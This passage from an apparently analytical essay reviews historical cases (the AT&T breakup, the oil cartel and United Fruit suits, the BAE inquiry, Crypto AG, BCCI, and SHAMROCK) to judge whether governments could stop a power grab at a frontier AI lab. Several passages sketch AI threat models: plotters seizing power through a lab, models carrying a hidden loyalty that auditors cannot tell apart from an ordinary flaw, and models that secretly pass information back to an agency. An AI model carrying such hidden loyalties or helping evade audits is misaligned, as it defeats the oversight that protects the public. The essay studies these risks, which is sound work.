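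The case also depended on Reagan's restraint. Baxter worked for him, and an order to drop the case would probably have ended it, or at least led to a public fight in Greene's court. Neither Bolling nor the Federal Judicial Center explains why Reagan did not give that order. He may have remembered the scandal over the 1956 settlement, or preferred to leave a quarrel between departments to the lawyers, but both explanations are conjecture.

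The progress of the trial explains why AT&T gave in, but not why Baxter refused to drop the case, since he refused five months before Greene's September ruling. In the 1950s, AT&T had faced little risk of losing at trial because the earlier case had barely begun. An agency hoping to win concessions from a lab would similarly need a credible case, which took the Justice Department years to build against AT&T.

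The growth of substitutes for AT&T's network probably made the breakup less dangerous, but there is no evidence that it caused the breakup. In his 1982 opinion, Greene cited testimony that the military had increasingly turned to its own systems and to suppliers other than AT&T. The testimony is persuasive because it came from former defence officials whom AT&T had called as witnesses, including a former Defense Secretary, Harold Brown. It contradicts Weinberger's claim that there was only one suitable network. But Greene was answering objections to a settlement that the parties had already reached, and there is no sign that Baxter had relied on the point.

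The military also lost less in 1984 than it had stood to lose in 1956. Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, which did its weapons work, stayed with AT&T in both settlements. In 1956 the government gave up on separating them from AT&T partly on defence grounds, as Greene noted in 1981. In 1982 Baxter's theory was about the local companies, and AT&T most wanted to keep its factories, so the two sides could agree on this without the Pentagon's help. The Justice Department has therefore never shown that it could separate those businesses from AT&T over military objections.

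Baxter had an advantage because breaking up a telephone company did not threaten the Justice Department's own work. Officials confronting an AI lab might not. If prosecutors used the lab's models to search evidence and prepare cases, they too would have something to lose, and they might find the Defense Department's objections more reasonable.

A breakup would also be far too slow to stop a power grab. More than nine years passed between the second suit and the separation of the local companies. Greene rejected calls to separate them at once, because that could have disrupted communications for months or years, with consequences for defence that he called "incalculable". Instead, he let AT&T plan its own breakup, subject to his approval. That was acceptable for a company accused of overcharging its rivals, but plotters at a lab would gain months of warning and, like the steel executives in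 1952, stay in charge in the meantime.

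## Prosecutions weakened or dropped on national security grounds: oil companies, United Fruit and BAE Systems

Baxter could refuse the Defense Secretary in 1981 because Reagan left the Bell decision to him. In three other cases the security argument prevailed, at least for a time. In 1953 Truman asked for a civil suit to replace a criminal inquiry into the largest American oil companies. Later that year the Eisenhower administration held back an antitrust suit against the United Fruit Company, which supplied most of America's bananas. In 2006 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) in Britain stopped investigating alleged bribery in an arms deal with Saudi Arabia, whose main contractor was BAE Systems, Britain's largest weapons manufacturer.

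The prosecutors did not need any of these companies for their own work, but other officials warned them that a case would harm the country.

### The oil companies

According to the U.S. Naval Academy's *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, four cabinet secretaries asked Franklin Roosevelt in June 1943 to create a state corporation that would buy all of Aramco, the company with the Saudi oil concession. Aramco's owners, Standard Oil of California and the Texas Company, refused to sell. They also refused a later request for a one-third share, and by November the officials had given up. This is a small piece of evidence against the idea that a state will take control of a supplier it thinks vital, although the government only offered to buy Aramco and never tried to seize it.

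After the war a Senate committee asked why the Navy was paying so much for Middle Eastern oil. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, investigated and finished a staff report in October 1951. The report described agreements, dating back to 1928, among seven American and European companies. On 23 June 1952 Truman told the Justice Department to put the matter to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that can demand documents and decide whether to bring criminal charges.

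Britain told the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, later BP, not to hand over papers about business outside the United States, and the Netherlands gave its companies a similar instruction. In January 1953 the Departments of State, Defense, and the Interior set out the American objections to prosecution for the National Security Council in *Security and International Issues Arising From the Current Situation in Petroleum*. They argued that Europe and the United States could get the imports they needed only from the Middle East and Venezuela, and that only American and British companies could produce enough oil there. Iran had nationalized its oil industry in 1951 and lost most of its production, and the departments warned that other governments might also nationalize theirs if Washington treated the companies as criminals. They added that foreign readers would take an indictment for a conviction.

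State and Defense therefore recommended ending the grand jury inquiry and letting the Attorney General bring a civil suit instead. They hoped a consent decree would make a trial unnecessary. Interior agreed with the analysis but did not join the recommendation.

Metzger (1952), a State Department lawyer, wrote in the memorandum *Anti-Trust Oil Case* that a senior colleague wanted to end the inquiry without any suit and that the Defense Department leaned the same way. Metzger called a civil suit "the least bad thing".

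The State Department knew that its evidence of harm was thin. In *Additional Material on Foreign Reaction to U.S. Actions in Regard to Oil*, Evans, who ran the department's materials policy office, conceded to a colleague that the paper was "not very specific" about the damage and that nobody could be certain of it. He still thought the risk too great to take. He also had a reason that he said "cannot very well be mentioned in the NSC". The prosecutor had been saying things in court that would appeal to opponents of oil imports, and Evans feared that a trial would produce more such statements. The paper was written to warn of foreign nationalism, but it also served one side of a domestic argument about trade.

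The Department of Justice, in *The Grand Jury Investigation of the International Oil Cartel*, replied that the cartel was itself "a serious threat to our national security". It accused the companies of holding back drilling at home, which left the country short of reserves for a war. It also accused them of overcharging the agency that ran American aid to Europe by about $70 million in three years, and of colluding on bids for military fuel. The Defense Department had supplied the evidence about the bids, so it was asking for leniency towards companies it had reason to think were cheating it. Justice added that a grand jury works in secret, and that officials from State, Defense and the CIA were already helping with sensitive material. It expected a criminal case to take 12 to 15 months and a civil one four to six years.

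Truman sided with State and Defense on 12 January 1953, eight days before he left office. In his *Letter to the Attorney General on the Grand Jury Investigation* (1953), he wrote that civil litigation might serve national security best, but only if the companies handed over the documents a court had already ordered them to produce. The companies turned the offer down, according to *World Oil* (1953), a report the following week in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. The Eisenhower administration ended the criminal proceedings anyway.

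The civil suit, filed in April 1953, named five American companies: the Standard Oil companies of New Jersey and California, Socony-Vacuum (later Mobil), the Texas Company (later Texaco) and Gulf. At the State Department's request, the Attorney General had removed six others from the list, including Aramco, Anglo-Iranian and Royal Dutch Shell. Phleger, the State Department's legal adviser, reported this in the memorandum *Civil Anti-trust Oil Case* and suggested sending the Attorney General a note of thanks.

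### Defendants as partners in Iran

Within months the government needed the defendants to help sell Iranian oil, which had hardly reached world markets since the nationalization. In August 1953 the American and British intelligence services helped to overthrow the prime minister responsible for the nationalization, and Washington wanted oil money to support the new government. Selling the oil required companies with enough tankers and customers.

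The National Security Council (1953) discussed the difficulty on 30 December. Walter Bedell Smith, the second-ranking official at the State Department, said a consortium would have to replace Anglo-Iranian, and its American members would almost certainly include the companies accused in the antitrust suit. Brownell, the Attorney General, answered that by approving the plan the Council would adopt a policy "contrary to the anti-trust laws". Smith and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles agreed that this was substantially correct. Brownell thought Congress would have to change the law, and expected a political fight if anyone asked it to.

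Instead, Brownell gave the Council a legal opinion early in 1954 that let the plan go ahead. The opinion did set some limits. A State Department (1954) telegram shows officials rewriting the terms in April to fit it, and according to another State Department document, it did not authorize the companies to agree on production cuts elsewhere in the Middle East. That autumn all five defendants joined the consortium, with a combined share of 40%.

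Jersey Standard and Gulf settled the antitrust suit by consent decree in 1960. Time's *The Big Split* interpreted the two settlements as accepting that what is monopoly at home may be "sometimes a necessity abroad". The last of the litigation ended in 1968, nearly fifteen years after the government filed the suit. The Justice Department had expected it to take six years at most.

Kaufman (1977), in *Oil and Antitrust*, a history based on Justice Department files, concludes that Truman and Eisenhower both softened the case against the oil companies for security reasons. The decrees dealt with marketing and prices and left the companies' joint production alone. Kaufman cites a Justice Department lawyer who wrote in 1966 that the companies' power lay in their jointly owned oilfields and refineries, which the department had been unable to challenge. We would expect this if the government's dependence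 on a company shields it, because the decrees avoided the part of the business that the government wanted to protect.

American officials argued on the companies' behalf that foreign governments might cut the oil supply, so no company had to threaten to stop pumping.

### United Fruit and the coup in Guatemala

In the early 1950s the Justice Department also wanted to sue United Fruit. The company owned large estates in Guatemala, where President Jacobo Árbenz was taking some of its land for redistribution. He offered compensation based on the low values the company had declared for tax. The Eisenhower administration regarded his government as communist-dominated and was planning to remove him.

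A June 1953 report prepared for the National Security Council, quoted in a student history project at the College of Wooster, records the Justice Department's view that United Fruit's violations were pervasive and included price-fixing. The report advises that suing then, "regardless of the merits of the action under U.S. law", would damage national security and strengthen Árbenz. The Justice Department held off for a year.

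The Council discussed the question again on 17 June 1954, according to minutes also published by the College of Wooster. Robert Cutler, the president's national security assistant, recused himself because a bank he was connected with had ties to United Fruit. Brownell wanted to go ahead with the suit if the Council had no security objection. Defense Secretary Wilson, who had signed AT&T's letter a year earlier, doubted that this was the right time. Eisenhower thought the Justice Department should sue if the company had broken the law, as it seemed to have done. Secretary of State Dulles saw an advantage in suing because many Central Americans believed that American policy served only to protect the company.

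His brother Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, asked for a little more time. He said an announcement in the next few days might support Árbenz's position, but probably wouldn't in a month, when the situation would be clearer. The next day a force that the CIA had organized invaded Guatemala. Árbenz resigned on 27 June. The antitrust complaint was dated 2 July, according to the *Modified Final Judgment* of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana.

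The year's delay is therefore well documented. The evidence for the last two weeks is circumstantial. The filing date fits Allen Dulles's advice, but the president and the Secretary of State had both favoured going ahead, and the lawyers may have needed the time to finish their papers.

Historians disagree about how much United Fruit influenced the coup. According to a 2004 Foreign Service Journal article, *Bitter Fruit* (1982), by Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer, gave the company a decisive part in persuading Eisenhower to depose Árbenz. The article itself found no proof that the company helped to organize the coup or carry it out. John Foster Dulles denied at the time that the company's losses mattered, and History Cooperative quotes him as saying the problem would remain even if Guatemala "gave a gold piece for every banana".

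The antitrust papers fit his denial better than they fit *Bitter Fruit*, though they don't settle the matter. The administration sued United Fruit five days after Árbenz fell, which it would hardly have done if it served the company. It might have sued for appearances, and Time reported the suit as a blow to the legend that American policy existed for United Fruit's dividends, but the suit had real effects. In February 1958 the company accepted a consent decree without admitting anything. Time's *Banana Split* reports that the decree required the company, which held 60% of the American market, to create a new competitor with enough property to import about nine million stems of bananas.

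A year's delay did little harm to the antitrust suit against United Fruit, but it would matter far more if an AI lab had a plot under way. Brownell's deference to the National Security Council is a bad sign, because he asked its permission even though he was the country's chief law enforcement officer and believed he had a good case.

### BAE Systems and the Saudi threat

In 1985 Britain agreed to sell Saudi Arabia fighter aircraft and other arms under a deal called Al-Yamamah, paid for largely in oil. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), an independent investigator and prosecutor, began looking into alleged bribery connected with the deal in 2004. In 2005 BAE asked the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, to stop the inquiry, arguing that it would harm relations with Saudi Arabia and endanger a new sale of Typhoon fighters. Goldsmith consulted other ministers, and the inquiry continued.

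In 2006, as investigators were about to examine Swiss bank accounts, Saudi representatives told the British government that they would stop cooperating against terrorism and abandon the Typhoon purchase unless the inquiry ended. The SFO's director, Robert Wardle, resisted for some weeks. He met the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia three times, and the ambassador told him that British lives were at risk. Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote to Goldsmith urging him to weigh the danger. On 14 December Wardle announced that he was ending the inquiry.

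Two campaign groups, Corner House Research and Campaign Against Arms Trade, took him to court. The High Court ruled against him on 10 April 2008 in *Corner House Research & Campaign Against Arms Trade* (2008). According to New Law Journal's *Constitutional law* (2008), the court held that a director who stops a case because of a threat must show that he did "all that could reasonably have been done" to resist it. The judges worried that if courts let prosecutors give in too easily, others would learn that threats work. They also pointed out that anyone subject to British criminal law who made such a threat would risk a charge of attempting to pervert the course of justice.

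The Serious Fraud Office (2008) appealed to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, arguing that its director had wide discretion and that the courts had only a limited role in reviewing it. On 30 July all five judges agreed.

Lord Bingham, who gave the main judgment, reasoned that Parliament had entrusted decisions about investigations to the director and that courts should overturn them only in exceptional cases. The director must act in good faith and make the decision himself. The High Court should therefore have asked whether he could lawfully make the decision he did, rather than looking for proof that he had done everything possible to resist. He had taken advice from the best-informed person available, the ambassador, and then decided for himself. He concluded, in the words of the New Law Journal's report on the appeal, that "the public interest in protecting the lives of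 British citizens" outweighed the public interest in the inquiry. Bingham doubted that a responsible person in Wardle's position could have decided otherwise.

The judges also had to consider an international convention against bribery, which bars prosecutors from considering how a case might affect relations with another state. Wardle had said that he thought his decision complied with the convention and that he would have made the same decision even if it had not. The Lords found this sufficient and declined to say what the convention required. Baroness Hale agreed with the result with some regret, and found the affair "extremely distasteful", according to New Law Journal's *Decision right, message wrong* (2008).

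Wardle could not check the danger himself and relied on ministers and diplomats, most of whom wanted the inquiry to end. Saudi Arabia was also fighting al-Qaeda at home, so it had reasons to keep sharing intelligence with Britain whatever it threatened. The Lords' approach left little room to test any of this, because they were deciding whether Wardle had acted lawfully on what he was told.

### The American penalty

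The US Justice Department had opened its own inquiry in 2007. On 1 March 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in Washington to conspiring to defraud the United States, partly by giving false assurances about its anti-bribery controls, and paid a $400 million fine. The court papers covered the Saudi deals and described BAE sending more than £10 million and $9 million to a middleman's Swiss account, knowing that part of the money would very probably reach a Saudi official.

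However, the company was not convicted of bribery in either country. American prosecutors told the court that the charge BAE was pleading guilty to made a mandatory ban from European public contracts unlikely. In Britain, BAE admitted only an accounting offence over a radar sale to Tanzania, as part of a £30 million settlement in which the SFO also agreed not to prosecute it for earlier conduct. The judge who sentenced BAE that December said he was surprised that a prosecutor had granted such a broad indemnity.

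The United States therefore punished some of the conduct that Britain had stopped investigating. It was in a strong position because it was BAE's largest market and the company needed the Pentagon's orders. A foreign government could do the same to a frontier lab only if the lab needed its market, and an American lab whose main customer was the US government might not need it.

### Deciding to stop and being told to stop

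In Britain the prosecutor judged that continuing would do too much harm. In the oil case the president decided, over written objections from his own Justice Department, so Truman's letter was a stand-down order for the criminal inquiry. The United Fruit delay falls in between, since the Council asked and the Attorney General complied. In practice it can be hard to separate a prosecutor's own decision from one made under pressure. Wardle made the decision himself, but only after weeks of hearing from the prime minister, the Attorney General and the ambassador, and few officials would have found it easy to go on.

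The distinction matters because the two kinds of decision would work differently in a power grab. Wardle was weighing the harm to the whole country (his w in the earlier rule was close to 1), and he stopped because he thought terrorism threatened more harm than unpunished bribery. If he had been investigating a plot to take over the state, the same reasoning could have led him to continue. An order to stop offers no such safeguard, because the prosecutor must obey it however serious the offence. Truman had reasons he could defend, but a president friendly with the plotters could give the same order without any.

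Independence protects a prosecutor against orders but much less against bad information, such as the estimates that the Defense Department took from AT&T.

Orders can also stay hidden for a long time. Truman's letter was public, but the papers behind it stayed secret until the Senate Subcommittee on Multinational Corporations' *The International petroleum cartel, the Iranian consortium, and U.S. national security* (1974) printed them 21 years later. The Council's discussions of United Fruit were secret too, so newspaper readers in July 1954 knew only that the government was suing the company.

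## Companies that intelligence agencies owned or used: Crypto AG and BCCI

When Truman stopped the oil inquiry in 1953, he overruled prosecutors who knew what they were giving up. In two later cases, investigators never got that far because an intelligence service withheld information they needed. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments, and Swiss intelligence hid this from the Swiss police. The CIA also used the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) and knew for years that it was breaking the law, but did not warn the Federal Reserve, the main regulator of the bank's largest American subsidiary.

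Both arrangements served espionage, and neither company tried to take over a government. The officials who kept quiet were protecting a source of intelligence, and they might well have spoken up about a plot against their own state. But someone in government has to notice a power grab before the government can stop it, and these officials kept other parts of government uninformed for years.

### How the agencies came to own Crypto AG

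Crypto AG began making cipher machines in Switzerland in the 1950s. Its Swedish founder, Boris Hagelin, cooperated with American intelligence through an arrangement with the codebreaker William Friedman. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, calls this a "handshake deal." In 1970 the CIA and the BND became the company's joint owners under a secret agreement signed in Munich. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) reports that the BND called the operation Rubicon and the Americans called it Minerva.

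Crypto AG made strong machines for some customers and weak ones for others. The weak machines appeared to work normally, but the agencies could feasibly break their encryption. *The intelligence coup of the century*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted by The News International, draws on a CIA history of the operation and reports that sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975. Gizmodo Australia reports from the same history that in the 1980s the machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that American intelligence intercepted and 90% of those that the BND intercepted. The figures may be inflated, since the CIA was describing its own success.

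The secret was hardest to keep inside the company. In 1977 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, complained that it could suddenly no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. An engineer named Peter Frutiger had visited Damascus several times to deal with complaints and had apparently fixed the weaknesses without permission. According to The News International, the chief executive fired him, angering the CIA, which would have preferred to keep him quiet on the payroll.

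The BND left at the end of 1993 because it feared exposure. The CIA stayed until 2018, when it sold the company's assets, according to The Daily Beast. In February 2020 the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television published the story, using leaked copies of the CIA history and a German account. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) that people had long known about the rigged machines and that only the documents were new.

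### The Swiss police inquiries

The GPDel, a small Swiss parliamentary delegation that supervises the intelligence services, opened its own investigation two days after the story appeared and published the results that November. The GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) describes two failed police inquiries.

In 1977, a former head of research at Crypto AG (quite possibly Frutiger, though the delegation does not name him) contacted the Swiss federal police through army officers he knew. He told them that American and German intelligence owned the company and ordered it to weaken the machines it exported. This supports Davidson's argument that employees tend to expose plots, since the police learned the whole secret 43 years before the newspapers did.

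The police could not confirm it, however. The army's signals office advised them in 1979 to obtain a suspect machine abroad, but it took until 1982 to get one from a neighbouring country. The machine's circuits did not match the user manual, but in 1983 the office concluded that it could neither prove tampering nor rule it out. After that, the office concentrated on the security of Switzerland's own machines and had no staff left for the police's question. Auditors of AI models would face a similar difficulty if a model had a secret loyalty, because a weakness designed to escape notice can look like an ordinary discrepancy.

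The second inquiry followed the arrest of Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman whom Iran held for nine months on suspicion of spying. He returned to Switzerland in January 1993. The company dismissed him that spring, and journalists took up his case. In March 1994 the police began asking who owned Crypto AG and whether it rigged its machines. By November they had questioned Bühler again and interviewed 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two of these people could describe any tampering, and the rest had only heard rumours. The police traced the ownership only as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein with West German capital. In May 1995 they reported that they could not identify the true owners, and they never opened criminal proceedings. Two years later they sent Crypto AG, at its request, a letter summarizing their inconclusive findings.

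In autumn 1993, Switzerland's foreign intelligence service learned that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. The delegation found that the service nevertheless told the police it had no indication of foreign intelligence behind the company. The service also left the defence minister uninformed in a note it wrote for him in March 1994, although its head knew the truth by then.

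The delegation found no sign that politicians had obstructed the police. The justice minister wanted an answer and was still looking for one after the inquiry closed. His ministry had also asked a member of parliament on Crypto AG's board to use his influence with the company. According to the CIA history, the management told the board member who the owners were that same spring, and he told the defence minister. The board member denied knowing, and the former defence minister did not remember being told. The delegation could not settle the matter, and it noted that the CIA history contained provable errors about Switzerland.

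### How Switzerland became a partner

The Swiss service kept quiet because it wanted to read the messages too. From 1993 it collected customer lists and technical details of the weak machines. After it became a civilian office in 2001, it could continue only because the Americans agreed to let it have the information. The delegation therefore considered this cooperation between two services, which Swiss law allowed, and concluded that Switzerland shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did.

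It objected to the secrecy inside the government. Apart from the head of the service, only one or two officials knew of the operation at any time, and no defence minister learned of it until 2019. In 2007 the service's officials told the delegation that many manufacturers built weaknesses into machines for certain customers, that American intelligence was behind the practice, and that Switzerland could benefit from it. They did not mention that one of the manufacturers was Swiss. In 2017 the director of the successor service refused to accept a written note on the subject, and his deputy, who had known for years, supported him.

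In terms of the earlier rule, the head of the service in 1994 did not doubt the facts, so p was close to 1. C was the loss of the intelligence and of good relations with the Americans, and he decided on his own how much the harm to everybody else should count. The delegation thought elected leaders should have made that decision. The Swiss police did not know there was anything to weigh, whereas the prosecutor in the BAE case knew that ministers wanted him to stop and could weigh their reasons.

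The delegation also thought it obvious that the Americans knew Swiss involvement helped protect their operation. A service that has received some of the intelligence has its own reasons to keep the source secret, even from its own police.

After the disclosure, the Swiss government acted against the companies that had taken over Crypto AG's business, although its army relied on them for secure communications. In December 2019, with press coverage approaching, the economics ministry had already suspended their general export licences. It then supported a criminal complaint over Crypto AG's earlier exports, against the advice of federal prosecutors. In June 2020 the cabinet authorized the prosecution and put off all decisions on the companies' exports until it ended. The defence ministry had warned that the army depended on the companies, but it could not say what the bankruptcy of the worst-affected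 one would mean and did not seriously look into this until September. The prospect of losing a supplier evidently did not deter ministers who had never worked out the consequences. But they were punishing companies that had bought the business from the CIA, and no longer had to confront the CIA itself.

### What the CIA knew about BCCI

The Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi founded BCCI in 1972, and by 1991 it was a $20 billion bank. *The BCCI Affair*, a 1992 Senate Foreign Relations Committee report by Senators John Kerry and Hank Brown, lists the bank's crimes, including fraud worth billions of dollars, laundering drug money, supporting terrorism, and bribing officials in most of the 73 countries where it operated.

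American regulators wanted to keep BCCI out of the US banking system, so BCCI bought banks through front men. In 1981 a group of Middle Eastern investors asked the Federal Reserve for permission to take over a Washington bank holding company that later became First American. The Federal Reserve agreed on condition that BCCI would serve only as an adviser. But BCCI had lent the investors the money and held their shares as collateral.

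Before approving the purchase, the Federal Reserve asked the CIA whether it knew anything damaging about the investors, and the CIA said it did not. The CIA did not mention that two of them, Kamal Adham and Abdul Raouf Khalil, were the past and current liaisons between Saudi intelligence and the CIA. Federal Reserve staff learned about Adham's intelligence work anyway, but the Federal Reserve's chairman at the time later testified that he had not known about it and that the information might have led to further investigation. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the CIA's answer materially affected the decision.

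The CIA had been gathering information on BCCI since 1979 and learned in the early 1980s that it laundered money as an institution. By 1991 the agency had written several hundred reports on the bank. *BCCI, the CIA and Foreign Intelligence*, a chapter of the same Senate Foreign Relations Committee report, traces who received the three most important.

| Report | Main content | Who received it | Who did not |
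|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1985 | BCCI secretly owned a Washington bank holding company, and its senior managers approved of bribery | Treasury; Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks | Federal Reserve; Justice Department |
| Early 1986 | Most of the same information | State, Commerce and Treasury; National Security Council; NSA; Defense Intelligence Agency | Federal Reserve; Justice Department |
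| Early 1989 | A detailed account of BCCI's crimes, and its ownership of First American | Customs; FBI | Federal Reserve |

Only the Federal Reserve and the Justice Department had a legal duty to investigate what the first two reports described.

CIA records describe how the first report failed to reach the Federal Reserve. Douglas Mulholland, a career CIA officer who handled intelligence at the Treasury, called the information "dynamite" in January 1985 and said he had taken it straight to the Treasury Secretary. By April he was telling the CIA that the Treasury saw no need to ask for more information. The CIA believed it had done its duty by informing the Treasury and the Comptroller. Mulholland testified in 1992 that he had no right to pass the report on, because the CIA controlled it. Each side therefore had a reason to think that telling the Federal Reserve was someone else's job.

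The evidence has gaps. The CIA lost the original report and had to reconstruct it from its sources. Mulholland remembered a report on BCCI, but neither he nor the official who received it at the Comptroller's office remembered the part about First American. The former Treasury Secretary remembered nothing. The senators believed the CIA's records and questioned the two officials' candour.

### The CIA's own accounts

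The CIA kept using BCCI after learning that the bank was a criminal enterprise. The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Over BCCI Scandal Draws in More Agencies* reports that the agency admitted using the bank to make deposits for covert operations. The CIA also had accounts at First American. Richard Kerr, the acting director, testified in October 1991 that the agency's use of BCCI was limited and routine and that nobody at the bank knew about it. Auditors from the Senate's intelligence committee confirmed this, but the CIA would not let Senator Kerry's staff read their report.

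Officials disagreed about whether the CIA interfered with an investigation of BCCI. William von Raab, a former head of the Customs Service, told Kerry's staff that his agents had found CIA accounts at the bank and had been told to leave them alone. The federal prosecutor on the case said he had found no CIA involvement with the bank, and a senior Justice Department official testified that nobody from the CIA had tried to obstruct the inquiry. Even if von Raab was right, the instruction covered a few accounts and the case continued. The senators described the CIA's failure to inform the right authorities as inadvertent, so they evidently did not think the agency had kept quiet to protect its accounts.

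The senators were more suspicious about personal connections. Richard Helms, a former CIA director, drafted a letter in 1978 to protect an Iranian businessman from liability for lending his name to BCCI's first attempt to buy the Washington bank. The businessman had financed Helms's consulting firm. Helms called the allegation that he was involved "absolute nonsense", but the senators had his telex. A retired CIA station chief went to work for Adham. Former insiders could have been the first to warn the government, but there is no record that these men did. Kerr said the CIA had no information about Adham's and Khalil's roles in BCCI, which the senators found hard to believe.

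BCCI officials and a business associate also suspected that William Casey, CIA director from 1981 to 1987, had reached a private understanding with Abedi. One BCCI official described meetings between them at a Washington hotel. The CIA found no record of any relationship. By the time of the inquiry, Casey had died and Abedi was incapacitated, so the senators could not resolve the question.

### Who closed the bank

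When the Senate report came out, Brown said the CIA could have stopped BCCI years earlier and saved depositors tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars (Los Angeles Times, 1992). He may be right, but I doubt it, because other authorities had information and did not stop BCCI. The Federal Reserve had substantial circumstantial evidence in 1981 that BCCI was behind the purchase. In early 1989, tax investigators gave the Fed important information about First American, which it failed to follow up properly.

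The Justice Department charged BCCI in Florida in 1988 with laundering drug money. The plea agreement of January 1990 let the bank keep operating, and the department then largely stopped investigating it. Former colleagues who now represented BCCI lobbied department officials in Washington, and those officials then lobbied state regulators to let the bank stay open.

Robert Morgenthau, the New York District Attorney, broke the case. As a local prosecutor, he was outside the federal chain of command. He began investigating in 1989 with information from Kerry's staff. Federal prosecutors obstructed his requests for evidence, and one of them lied to his office about whether material existed. His questions revived the Federal Reserve's inquiry and led BCCI's auditors to examine the bank more closely.

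By then the Bank of England had known of evidence of fraud for more than a year. It had kept this from a million depositors while it tried to rescue the bank with money from Abu Dhabi's rulers, BCCI's main shareholders. An indictment in New York would have caused a run on BCCI and ruined the plan. The threat of indictment helped persuade the Bank of England to close BCCI on 5 July 1991.

The Federal Reserve had not pressed to close BCCI everywhere, partly because it needed about $190 million from Abu Dhabi to keep First American from collapsing. This dependence on BCCI's shareholders is the clearest example of dependence in the affair. The CIA's use of BCCI seems to have mattered much less to the outcome.

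Congress had trouble finding out what the CIA had known about BCCI. In March 1991 CIA staff twice told Kerry's investigators that the agency had written nothing about the bank. In July the director admitted to two documents. Kerr did not publicly disclose the hundreds of others until October, after Kerry warned that the confirmation of Robert Gates as CIA director would otherwise be delayed. Senators had that leverage because Gates needed their votes.

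### The intelligence gained

The Swiss defence of the Crypto AG operation is that it benefited the country. Philippe Bauer, a member of the parliamentary delegation, called it a service to the country and mentioned a hostage affair in Libya, according to Swissinfo. The delegation as a whole agreed, and knew of cases in which the decoded messages had been very useful to the government and the army. Knowledge gained from the operation also gave Switzerland something to trade with other services and helped it find and repair weaknesses in machines it had bought. Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, although another company did.

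The CIA could point to years of reporting on how BCCI laundered drug money and worked for the terrorist Abu Nidal. Kerr conceded that the agency might have made a mistake in not alerting the Justice Department and the Federal Reserve (Los Angeles Times, *CIA Says It May Have Made a Mistake on BCCI*, 1991), but he also testified that he was "not sure it was a bad decision".

The defence is stronger for Crypto AG, whose victims were mostly foreign governments, than for BCCI, whose depositors lost their savings. The CIA could also have informed the Federal Reserve in confidence, as it informed the Treasury. A source's value is also a poor reason to hide the facts from the ministers who are supposed to judge that value.

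An agency could be tempted to make the same bargain with a frontier lab, as American agencies have worked with telephone and internet companies. Suppose it persuaded a lab to sell foreign customers models that secretly passed information back. The agency would want auditors kept away from that part of the models, and a chief executive could hide a loyalty to himself there. The agency would be the only outside body that knew where to look. It might find the hidden loyalty if its own experts could examine the models without the lab's help, as Swiss experts could with the cipher machines their government bought.

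## Telephone and internet companies in US surveillance programmes

Unlike BCCI, which committed its crimes for profit while the CIA kept quiet about them, American telegraph and telephone companies probably broke the law because intelligence agencies asked them to. For thirty years after the Second World War, and again after September 2001, they gave the government access to customers' messages without warrants. After the public learned of the later programme, Congress shielded the companies from lawsuits.

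### Operation SHAMROCK

From August 1945 until May 1975, army codebreakers and then the NSA received copies of most international telegrams leaving the United States. The Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, thought this operation, codenamed SHAMROCK, was probably the government's largest interception programme affecting Americans. RCA Global and ITT handed over nearly all their international traffic. Western Union supplied a narrower selection of foreign messages.

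Army representatives recruited the companies within days of Japan's surrender. An ITT official refused at first. The army then persuaded Western Union and told ITT that it surely would not want to be the only company to refuse. The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part because the Communications Act of 1934 prohibited the companies from disclosing messages. The executives were willing to ignore this advice if Attorney General Tom Clark promised to protect them. The committee found no record that Clark made the promise, but the companies began handing over telegrams anyway.

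In December 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal, saying he spoke for Truman, assured ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The next year his office asked Congress to change the 1934 law. A Senate committee approved the amendment in private, but the Defense Department did not want a public debate and the proposal went no further. Forrestal's successor renewed the assurances in 1949, apparently for the last time. Later managers assumed the arrangement was valid, and none could recall anyone asking whether the NSA read American customers' telegrams.

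In the 1960s the NSA began using computers to pick out messages to and from people on "watch lists", which came to include opponents of the Vietnam War, and it read some of these messages. Attorney General Elliot Richardson stopped the NSA from giving this material to the FBI and Secret Service in 1973, a year after the Supreme Court had required warrants for wiretapping domestic groups. But prosecutors also dropped a criminal case that year rather than describe the watch lists in court.

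The government resisted the congressional inquiries too. *Interception of International Telecommunications by the National Security Agency*, a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, describes how President Gerald Ford claimed executive privilege, a president's right to withhold information, over the companies' evidence. The Attorney General asked two private companies to honour the claim. Both testified anyway, and one handed over an old list of NSA targets.

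Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. Agencies generally needed an order from a new secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, to wiretap in the United States for foreign intelligence. A company could help without a court order if the Attorney General certified in writing that the law required no warrant and that all statutory requirements had been met. Such a certificate protected the company from lawsuits.

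### The warrantless programme after September 2001

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to bypass that court. In 2013 the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked a 2009 draft history of the programme by the agency's inspector general. According to the draft, companies supplied the content of international calls and emails when the NSA believed one party was linked to terrorism. They also supplied bulk records of calls and internet traffic, showing who had contacted whom and when.

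The Senate intelligence committee reported in October 2007 on the legal assurances given to the companies. The companies had received letters at regular intervals saying that the president had authorized the programme. All but one of the letters also said that the Attorney General had determined it to be lawful. The remaining letter, which covered less than sixty days, said that the White House counsel, the president's own lawyer, had made that determination.

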